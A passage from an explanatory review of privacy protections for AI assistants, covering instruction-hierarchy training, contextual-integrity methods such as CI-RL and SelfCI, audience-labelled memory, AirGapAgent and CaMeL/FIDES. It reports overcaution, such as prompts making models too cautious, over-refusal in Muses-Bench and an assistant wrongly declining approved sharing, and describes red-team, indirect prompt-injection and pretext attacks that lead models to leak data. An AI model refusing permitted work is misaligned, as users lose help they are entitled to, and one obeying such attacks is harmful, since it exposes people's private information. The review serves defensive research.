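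To test the trained GPT-5-Mini, 127 paid workers attacked it and could refine their attempts. They succeeded in 31 of 265 tasks (11.7%), compared with 98 of 271 (36.2%) for the original model, even though they made more attempts per task against the trained one. When the trained model also checked its own answers for violations, they succeeded in 7.1%. Training lowered the model's win rate against OpenAI's older o1 in ordinary chat from 71% to 66%, but hardly changed its maths and science scores.

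OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a stronger automated attacker, which the company now uses to make its models more robust. Indirect attacks, which arrive through tools, still succeed much more often than direct ones. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on 3.77% of indirect attacks, according to TechRepublic. In OpenAI's October 2026 tests, GPT-6 Sol failed on 2.87% of indirect attacks and 0.01% of direct ones. GPT-6 Luna, the model for free accounts, failed on 4.20% and 0.21%. The GPT-6 figures come from 鲍's *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*, a report on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn. OpenAI used the GPT-Red method for both training and testing, so the scores mostly measure resistance to a familiar kind of attacker.

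### Why obedience isn't enough

*Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) gives an example that a ranking of instructions can settle. A system prompt forbids sharing project details outside the organisation, and an incoming email implies a request for them. The email ranks lowest, so the model should withhold the details. This works only because the system prompt includes a rule about project details.

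Suppose Hanna asks her assistant to tell a client that Thursday's meeting has moved, and no instruction mentions her health. The assistant could write "Hanna has another commitment" or "Hanna will be at the hospital". Both replies follow every instruction, so the ranking allows either. CIMemories also involves no attacks or forbidden orders, yet GPT-5 revealed a quarter of the attributes where they didn't belong. The ranking can also favour the wrong answer. If an employer's system prompt told the assistant to report staff illnesses, the ranking alone would put that instruction above Hanna's request for privacy.

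### Prompting a model to consider the norms

One method is to prompt the model to judge each flow of information before it writes. Ghalebikesabi et al. (2025), in *Privacy Awareness for Information-Sharing Assistants*, found that this worked well for filling in web forms for which people had labelled the appropriate details.

Microsoft's *Reducing Privacy leaks in AI* describes a more structured version called PrivacyChecker. The prompt makes the model list each information flow with the five elements of contextual integrity, then decide whether to allow it. Microsoft tested it on PrivacyLens, a benchmark in which an agent that has gathered private material with its tools must act, for example by sending an email. Leakage fell from 33% to 8% for GPT-4o and from 36% to 7% for DeepSeek-R1, and Microsoft reports that the agents could still do their tasks.

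Microsoft also compared PrivacyChecker with a general request for discretion, using OpenAI's o3 and live tools such as Gmail. PrivacyChecker reduced leakage from 24.3% to 6.7% in workflows with two tools, but only from 28.6% to 16.7% with three. Listing the information flows evidently helps, but many leaks remain in longer workflows.

### Rewarding the right disclosures

Lan, Inan and colleagues (2025), in *Contextual Integrity in LLMs via Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning*, began with a similar reasoning prompt, CI-CoT, and then trained models to use it better. Their method, CI-RL, gives each answer the score

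needed facts included / all needed facts − unsuitable facts included / all unsuitable facts.

An answer with all four needed facts and one of five unsuitable ones scores 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. An answer that reveals everything or nothing scores 0, so the model has to learn to tell the needed facts from the unsuitable ones.

Microsoft gives these PrivacyLens results, with helpfulness on a scale from 0 to 3:

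| Model | Leakage, original | Leakage, CI-CoT | Leakage, CI-RL | Helpfulness, original | Helpfulness, CI-CoT | Helpfulness, CI-RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 47.9% | 28.8% | 31.1% | 1.78 | 1.17 | 1.84 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 50.3% | 44.8% | 33.7% | 1.99 | 2.13 | 2.08 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.2% | 21.3% | 18.5% | 1.05 | 1.29 | 1.18 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 52.9% | 42.8% | 33.9% | 2.37 | 2.27 | 2.30 |

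Microsoft says that the prompt made models too cautious and that training corrected this. That is clearly true of Mistral, but two of the other models became more helpful with the prompt. Training reduced leakage by about a third for three models but did not reduce it for Llama, which already leaked the least and was also the least helpful.

### Two teachers from one model

A single score doesn't tell a model which sentence earned or lost the points. SelfCI, the method in *It Takes Two*, gives the model feedback on every token. Its goal closely resembles non-interference. If A is the information that task T needs and U is the unsuitable information, an ideal model satisfies

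P(y | A, U, T) = P(y | A, T)

for every answer y. The answer can depend on A, but U must make no difference.

A simple approach is to train the model to answer as it would without U. In the SelfCI experiments, this reduced unsuitable disclosures, but the model also left out more of the needed facts. Removing U doesn't teach a model which parts of A to use or how to use them.

SelfCI instead makes two teachers from the model itself. The training data specify which facts are suitable, and the model writes reasons for including or withholding each one. One teacher sees the reasons for including facts, and the other sees the reasons for withholding them. As the student writes an answer, training pulls its next-token probabilities towards those of both teachers by minimising

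½ × KL(student, include) + ½ × KL(student, withhold),

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The best compromise gives each token a probability proportional to √(p × q), where p and q are the teachers' probabilities. Suppose the first teacher gives "hospital" 30% and the second gives it 0.3%, while both give "away" 30%. The square roots are 0.03 and 0.3, so the student should prefer "away" by ten to one.

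The main comparison used Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a model with 4 billion parameters. The first three columns of results show performance on new tasks similar to the training tasks.

| Method | Withheld unsuitable facts | Included needed facts | Did both | PrivacyLens leakage | CIMemories violations after 48 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 58.1% | 65.8% | 36.2% | 56.6% | About 26% |
| CI-RL | 69.0% | 63.0% | 45.2% | 53.8% | About 21% |
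| SelfCI | 85.2% | 64.1% | 55.3% | 47.1% | Under 5% |

On the familiar tasks, SelfCI withheld far more information than CI-RL and included at least as much of what was needed. However, it both withheld and included the right information only 55% of the time.

The CIMemories result is impressive but incomplete, because *It Takes Two* gives no completeness score for it. A model can reduce violations by writing shorter messages. The small model may have written sparse messages even before training, because its violation rate was already close to GPT-5's 25%, while the much larger Qwen 3 32B reached 69% in the original benchmark. Differences in the prompts could also explain this gap. The comparison between the three versions is more reliable than the absolute rates, but it doesn't show whether the version with the 5% rate wrote useful messages.

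The gain on PrivacyLens is smaller, with leakage down by about a sixth and helpfulness unchanged. CIMemories is probably closer to the training tasks, since in both the model chooses which facts about a person to include in a message, whereas PrivacyLens involves a history of tool use. SelfCI reduced PrivacyLens leakage for six of the study's seven models and slightly raised it for the other.

### The same memories under headings

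Hannoon and colleagues had a classifier model sort each memory under one of eleven headings, such as health or schedule. In the most successful version, the classifier could add headings of its own, such as "family".

That version lowered average leakage across seven models on PersistBench from 56% to about 47%. Failures to use a needed memory also fell, from 23.3% to 20.7%. Fixed headings lowered leakage by 5.7 points, and a two-level tree lowered it by 4.2.

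Headings are therefore a simple improvement that did not visibly reduce usefulness, though nearly half of these difficult samples still failed. They worked least well for memories that belonged to more than one area. Hanna's appointment fits under both "health" and "schedule", and if it appeared under "schedule", a question about Thursday would make it look relevant. The test also covered only answers to the user, not messages to other people.

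### Harmless training that undoes discretion

Training can also make a model less discreet, even when none of the training examples violates anyone's privacy. For *Privacy Collapse*, Goel, Emde and colleagues (2026) wrote 3,000 requests to an office assistant, each with two equally effective responses. In one, the assistant asked before looking through emails and files. In the other, it used whatever seemed relevant without asking, which was appropriate for a personal assistant. The researchers then fine-tuned copies of six models on one set of responses or the other.

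On PrivacyLens, where the models now had to choose between protecting information and leaking it, accuracy barely changed after training on the cautious version. After training on the proactive version, it fell by an average of 70% relative to the original score, and by 98% for GPT-4o mini. That model therefore answered at most 2% of the questions correctly, while guessing would have given about half. It systematically chose disclosure, which forgetting the norm would not explain on its own. On CIMemories, the average drop was 15%.

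Goel and colleagues found smaller drops with more ordinary data:

| Training data | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4.1 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations about emotions | −24.3% | −20.4% |
| The same, with irrelevant demographic details added | −33.3% | −22.1% |
| Customer support chats | −17.1% | −18.9% |
| Code that prints internal variables for debugging | −20.2% | −18.8% |

Fine-tuning on school maths problems had almost no effect, so fine-tuning alone wasn't the cause. The researchers suggest that the harmful datasets all teach a model to treat anything in its context as available for use. The debugging code is the most surprising case because it contains no personal information.

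Ordinary tests didn't reveal the problem. Training on the emotional or customer support conversations changed scores on AgentHarm, a test of how agents respond to harmful requests, by at most 2%. Scores on a test of common-sense knowledge stayed stable or improved.

Removing the 10% of examples that pushed the model's internal states furthest from privacy reduced the drop for the emotional conversations from 24.3% to 14.9% in GPT-4o mini. Replacing half of the proactive office data with cautious data reduced that model's drop from 98% to 65%. Both remedies still left a serious loss. Prompts containing up to 256 examples of proactive behaviour had no significant effect, so the damage seems to come from changes to the model's weights. The experiments used older models and only supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate examples. Reinforcement learning might have a different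 effect.

### Attackers, hints and later training

Instruction-hierarchy training has the best evidence of working outside its training tasks. After this training, GPT-5-Mini improved on most of the unfamiliar benchmarks, though its score for conflicts between system and developer messages stayed at 86%. It was also tested against people who could adapt their attacks. But when Guo and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train an attacker against the finished model, the attacker's success rate kept rising, although more slowly when a second check was applied to the answers.

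The results for CI-RL, SelfCI and sorted memories all come from tests without such an attacker. *It Takes Two* leaves malicious instructions for future work and examines only final answers, so a secret could still leak through reasoning, tool calls or newly saved memories. The training data also specify exactly which facts are suitable to share, but Hanna and her colleagues may disagree about which ones are.

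CI-RL also misses information that can be inferred from an answer, because it subtracts points only for unsuitable facts that appear in the answer. An assistant that asks a hotel to refrigerate some insulin but never writes "diabetes" could therefore get full marks. OpenAI's tests of the instruction hierarchy include a maths tutor that may give hints but must not give away the solution. In the example in *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026), the tutor correctly refuses to solve x² + 2x + 1 = 0, then rewrites it as (x + 1)(x + 1) = 0 and asks what value of x makes this zero. The hint is good teaching, but it makes the answer, −1, easy to work out, and a similar hint about confidential information could reveal it.

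SelfCI might do better here, because its teachers influence every word, not just whether particular facts are mentioned. In one test, its next-token probabilities depended less on unsuitable information than those of the other methods. But nobody has tested it as InferPriv does, by asking a reader to guess the withheld facts from the answers.

Training might even increase statistical leakage. A program that fails every answer containing the PIN also rewards a model for leaving that number out of a random list. In experiments by Fairoze and colleagues, this avoidance revealed planted numbers, and a more formal confidentiality instruction could strengthen the signal. The tests by Guo and colleagues check answers one at a time, so they wouldn't detect this leakage.

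It is also unclear whether models trained with CI-RL or SelfCI still keep information confidential after further fine-tuning. Goel and colleagues didn't test this, so a company that fine-tunes such a model on its customer support chats should measure leakage again before using it.

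## Tests of systems that control access before the model reads

CI-RL and SelfCI leave Hanna's appointment in the context and train the model not to mention it. A program can instead decide, before it calls the model, whether the appointment may enter the context at all. Suppose Hanna's assistant takes part in the team chat on her behalf, and Joel asks it who will be away on Thursday and why. A system with access control handles his question in four steps:

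1. The program gets the audience from the chat service's list of members, here Hanna and nine colleagues.
2. It searches Hanna's memories and documents, but only those that all ten people may see.
3. The model writes an answer from the results.
4. If the model wants to act, for example by sending an email, the program checks whether the recipient may see the data involved.

Step 2 removes the appointment, so Joel can't get it however often he rephrases his question. Tests of such systems need to show whether the labels are right and how much useful information the assistant loses.

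### Memories labelled with their audience

Liu (2026), in *Authorization Before Context*, gives each memory m an audience Aud(m), the people who were present when the assistant recorded it. If V is the set of people who can read the current chat, m may enter the context only if

V ⊆ Aud(m),

which means that everyone present now was also present then. Hanna mentioned the hospital in private, so the audience is {Hanna}, and the rule keeps the appointment out of any chat with other people. A fact from the team chat can enter a later private chat with Joel, because he was there. If the program can't tell who is present, it admits only public memories.

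This is stricter than asking whether each reader may know a fact. If Hanna tells Joel and her manager about the appointment separately, the assistant records two memories with different audiences, and neither can enter a chat that includes both men. Liu accepts this overblocking because the program could avoid it only by judging from the content whether two memories contain the same fact.

In 79 synthetic scenarios, no forbidden fact entered the context and every permitted fact could. Any correct implementation of the rule would produce this result, so the test mainly checks for programming errors. Liu also made direct lookups return the same "not found" whether a record is missing or hidden, so Joel can't use them to learn that a record exists.

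### Summaries and merged memories

Assistants constantly rewrite what they store, and a summary can mix facts from several audiences. The first version of Liu's system withheld such summaries from everyone but the owner. Liu's *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* describes finer rules. Where possible, the program writes a separate summary for each audience. Otherwise, only people allowed to see every source may see the combined summary. If Hanna, her manager and Joel know that the project is late, but only Hanna and her manager know about the hospital, then only those two may see a sentence that contains both facts. If the program can't trace all of a summary's sources, it doesn't use the summary.

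An item's audience can widen only through a *grant*, an authenticated decision to show that item to one named group. The model can't issue a grant, and a grant doesn't carry over to summaries made later.

Liu tested two versions of the system on 10,000 invented histories. Neither placed a forbidden item in any of 200,000 contexts, while a search that ignored audiences did so in 82% of its contexts. The 82% isn't an estimate for real assistants, because the histories were designed to include similar facts about other people.

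The more informative result is that the system's first five search results contained 97% of the permitted memories needed for an answer, compared with 67% for the search that ignored audiences and 74% for a separate memory per conversation. Without access control, facts about other people took up some of the five places. On three public datasets without such competing facts, all the methods found the same share of the needed memories.

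The system falls slightly short of non-interference. Hidden memories still contribute to the word statistics the search uses to rank results, so they could affect the order of visible memories.

### Permissions for a whole office

Liu's assistant has one owner. *Collaborative Memory* (Rezazadeh, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a memory system for many users and several agents. Administrators specify which agents each user may call and which resources, such as databases, each agent may open. Every shared memory records the agents and resources that produced it. A user can receive a memory only if they may call every agent that produced it and the agent now serving them may open every resource it came from. If Joel loses access to the agent for the sales database, he also loses the memories that agent produced.

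Private memories stay with the user who created them. GPT-4o rewrites material for the shared store, with instructions to remove or anonymise sensitive details, so Hanna's privacy partly depends on the model's judgement. The experiments measured accuracy and how much work sharing saved. With five users whose questions overlapped by half, sharing reduced calls to outside resources by up to 61%. Rezazadeh and colleagues checked that users reached only permitted agents and resources, but they report no leakage rate for the text. They acknowledge that policy breaches remain possible. *Who Remembers What?* (2026), another study of shared memory, warns that even low leakage in its tests doesn't justify deployment without access control.

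Fan, Nie and Dai (2026), in *Harness-MU*, built a system for the Muses-Bench setting, where one assistant guards a resource that only some users may see. A program looks up each user's permissions, one model call plans whether to grant or refuse the request, and a separate call writes each user's answer. Ordinary code then searches each answer for protected strings and, if it finds one the recipient isn't authorised to see, replaces the answer with a refusal.

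| Model | Privacy before the final check | Privacy after it | Utility, one shared assistant | Utility, Harness-MU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 93.2% | 100% | 59.7% | 98.9% |
| Qwen3.6 35B | 99.8% | 100% | 71.5% | 99.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93.9% | 100% | 69.7% | 99.1% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 98.9% | 100% | 25.7% | 58.9% |

The gains in utility are impressive, and they suggest that much of the over-refusal in Muses-Bench came from having to serve everyone in one conversation. The perfect privacy score is weaker evidence, because the benchmark detects leaks by searching for the same strings as the final check, so a paraphrase would pass both. The leaks before the check also suggest that protected text had reached model calls answering unauthorised users. To stop those leaks, Harness-MU relies on an output filter, whereas Liu's system keeps the text away from the model. Users who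 receive Harness-MU's standard refusal also learn that they aren't on the authorised list, which confirms that the resource exists.

### Giving the model less to reveal

When Hanna's assistant books a restaurant, it may need her phone number but not her medical history. Data minimisation means passing on only what the task needs. *AirGapAgent* (Bagdasarian, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) divides the work between two models. The first receives the task and all of the user's data, but nothing that the outside party writes, and selects the data suitable for the task. The second talks to the outside party and has access to only the selected user data.

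The attack in the AirGapAgent tests was a question with a pretext, such as an alien invasion that made it vital to reveal the user's age. With Gemini Ultra, an ordinary agent withheld 88.5% of unsuitable items when the question was plain and 33.1% when it came with a pretext. AirGapAgent withheld 96.8% and 93.2%, respectively. It supplied 83.9% of suitable items in response to plain questions, compared with 91.6% for the ordinary agent. Today's models would probably reject the alien pretext, but the design doesn't depend on that, because no pretext can reach the model that selects which items to share.

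That model can still choose badly. When the researchers described the task only by its general area, such as "health" or "schedule", the average privacy score fell from 96.8% to 68.6%. If the outside party has a legitimate need for something else, the assistant has to ask the user.

Minimisation can also protect users from the company that runs the model. *GroupGPT* (Shen, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses a small model to rewrite personal details in group messages before a larger model in the cloud reads them. The other members of the chat still see the original messages.

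### Checking what leaves the system

*Information-flow control* lets an assistant read the private data it often needs for its work, but restricts where that data can go afterwards. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, does this with two models, as *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains. Suppose Hanna asks the assistant to summarise Thursday's agenda and email the summary to a client. A planning model reads her request and writes a short program that fetches the agenda, has it summarised and sends the email. A second model, which has no tools, reads the agenda and writes the summary. Each value carries a label recording where it came from and who may read it. Before sending the email, the program checks whether the client is among the permitted readers.

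An instruction hidden in the agenda can distort the summary, but it can't add a step to the plan. If the check covered every kind of outgoing request, it would also apply to an attack like EchoLeak.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a similar system built at Microsoft. Its labels combine by intersection, as Liu's do. Once the planning model has read an entry that only Hanna may see, anything it writes afterwards counts as readable by Hanna alone, so the model can no longer email the team. FIDES therefore keeps such data in a variable. The planning model can pass the variable to a tool without reading its contents, or query a separate model that has no tools with a narrow question about them.

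With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every prompt injection attack in AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that use tools. Without the policy checks, practical attacks succeeded against every design, including FIDES. Under the same checks, FIDES completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more when both used the stronger o1. With the checks off, its extra mechanisms reduced its usefulness by 6.3%.

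Tasks suffer most when the next step depends on hidden data. For example, an agent asked to "Complete the tasks due today in my to-do app" can't plan until it has read the list, and reading it may restrict what the agent can do next. The guarantee also covers only data that the agent passes on directly, so an outsider might still learn something from which action the agent took.

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) states that these systems assume the user, the planning model and the tools are trustworthy. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) says that CaMeL's plans are written in a form of Python, whose flexibility makes it hard to give strong guarantees about information flow. It recommends a simpler language designed for security.

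| Design | What reads the private data | What the program forbids | What the user may lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu's audience labels | The model, if everyone present may see it | Memories that someone present may not see | Facts told to people separately |
| AirGapAgent | A model that never sees the outsider's messages | Anything outside its selection | Details the task turns out to need |
| CaMeL and FIDES | A model without tools | Sending data to someone who isn't a permitted reader | Tasks whose steps depend on hidden data |

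### Separation in shipped products

The products described earlier mostly separate memory by workspace, as in Claude's projects, or let users turn it off for a chat, as in incognito and temporary chats. When OpenAI introduced group chats in ChatGPT in November 2025, it said they wouldn't use members' personal memories, whereas Copilot in Teams can draw on other chats belonging to the person asking.

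Keeping a completely separate memory for each conversation is easy to understand, but it also withholds facts that the group is entitled to, as happened in Liu's test. According to Liu, frameworks for building assistants, such as LangChain and Mem0, can similarly separate memories by user or session. But labeling a memory with Joel's name doesn't show whether Hanna told Joel alone or told a group that included him.

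### "Unavailable on Thursday"

Audience labels keep the appointment from the team, but the team still needs to know that Hanna will be out. If a model shortens the appointment to "Hanna is unavailable on Thursday," Liu's rules keep that sentence out of the team chat too, because it comes from a memory that only Hanna may see and so inherits the audience {Hanna}.

Someone or something therefore has to create the reduced fact, and someone with authority has to approve it for the team. Ordinary code can create it from the calendar with a fixed template that never gives the reason. If a model writes it instead, Hanna would need to read the exact text before approving it, because the model could write "unavailable for medical reasons".

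Hanna should approve the new sentence itself, because approving the appointment would let the whole record into the chat. Joel's word that she agreed isn't enough. Her employer could approve all such sentences in advance, as many offices do with calendars that show only "busy" or "free", but staff would have to know about the policy to rely on it. FIDES could support this by letting a model read the calendar but return only "yes" or "no", which a policy can release while keeping the entry private.

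If Hanna deletes the appointment, Liu's system also stops using every item derived from it. If she moves the appointment to Friday, the new sentence needs its own approval.

Liu also added the rules to an existing personal assistant and tested it on 42 scenarios, with five answers each. In the scenario where the owner had approved sharing a private memory, the assistant wrongly declined to answer all five times.

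### When the labels are wrong

The program enforces labels even when they are wrong. Liu simulated faults such as missing, outdated or forged evidence of who was present. A policy of continuing despite the fault exposed forbidden items in 11 of 13 opportunities. Three cautious policies exposed none, but they withheld between 11 and 27 of 43 items that people were entitled to until the identities were resolved.

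A correct label can also leave out important information, such as whom a fact is about and why it was shared. If Joel mentions Hanna's hospital visit in the team chat, the label makes the fact available to the whole team, and Hanna has no say because the label depends only on who was present. Hanna may have told her manager about the appointment so that he could arrange cover, but the assistant could bring it up again when he discusses her promotion with it.

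*AIM* (2026) describes a system that automatically classifies memories as private or shared and enforces the classification in the search index. Its review of existing benchmarks found none that tests this classification. A correct label has no effect if the search ignores it. Neo4j's *Cross-agent memory sharing*, the documentation for a memory library, warns that one of the library's searches accepts a session ID but doesn't filter by it.

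### Permitted facts that reveal more together

All these systems check whether a person may see each item, but MemJoin's cases show that harmless items can reveal a secret when combined. If Hanna's team is told on six successive Thursdays that she is unavailable, they may suspect medical treatment, even though she approved each statement. To prevent this, a system would have to consider everything the team has already learned, including what it learned without the assistant.

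AirGapAgent had the same problem on a small scale. The first model left the user's gender out of its selection in 73% of cases, but the second refused to state it in only 39%. Bagdasarian and colleagues point out that a model can guess gender from an email address.

### New colleagues and flexible sharing

When someone new joins a team chat, Liu's rule blocks the assistant from using anything it recorded there before, because the newcomer wasn't in the audience. This protects old confidences, but it also keeps the assistant from using a project plan that everyone in the chat already knows. Somebody would have to approve the plan again for the larger group. When someone leaves the company, the program can remove them from every stored audience. Liu describes this step but didn't test it, and it doesn't affect what the person has already read.

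Approving items one at a time is slow, and people tire of constant permission requests and tend to click "yes". Costa and colleagues mention this fatigue as a weakness of systems that ask the user to confirm each action. Sharing whole workspaces is more convenient. *Shared Selective Persistent Memory for Agentic LLM Systems* (2026) describes workspaces that contain task descriptions, settings and finished work but no chat transcripts, with separate roles for owners, editors and viewers. Hanna could share her holiday cover planner without sharing the conversations in which she built it. But viewers can also ask an AI about the data behind the finished work, so she would first have to remove any reasons for absences from that data.
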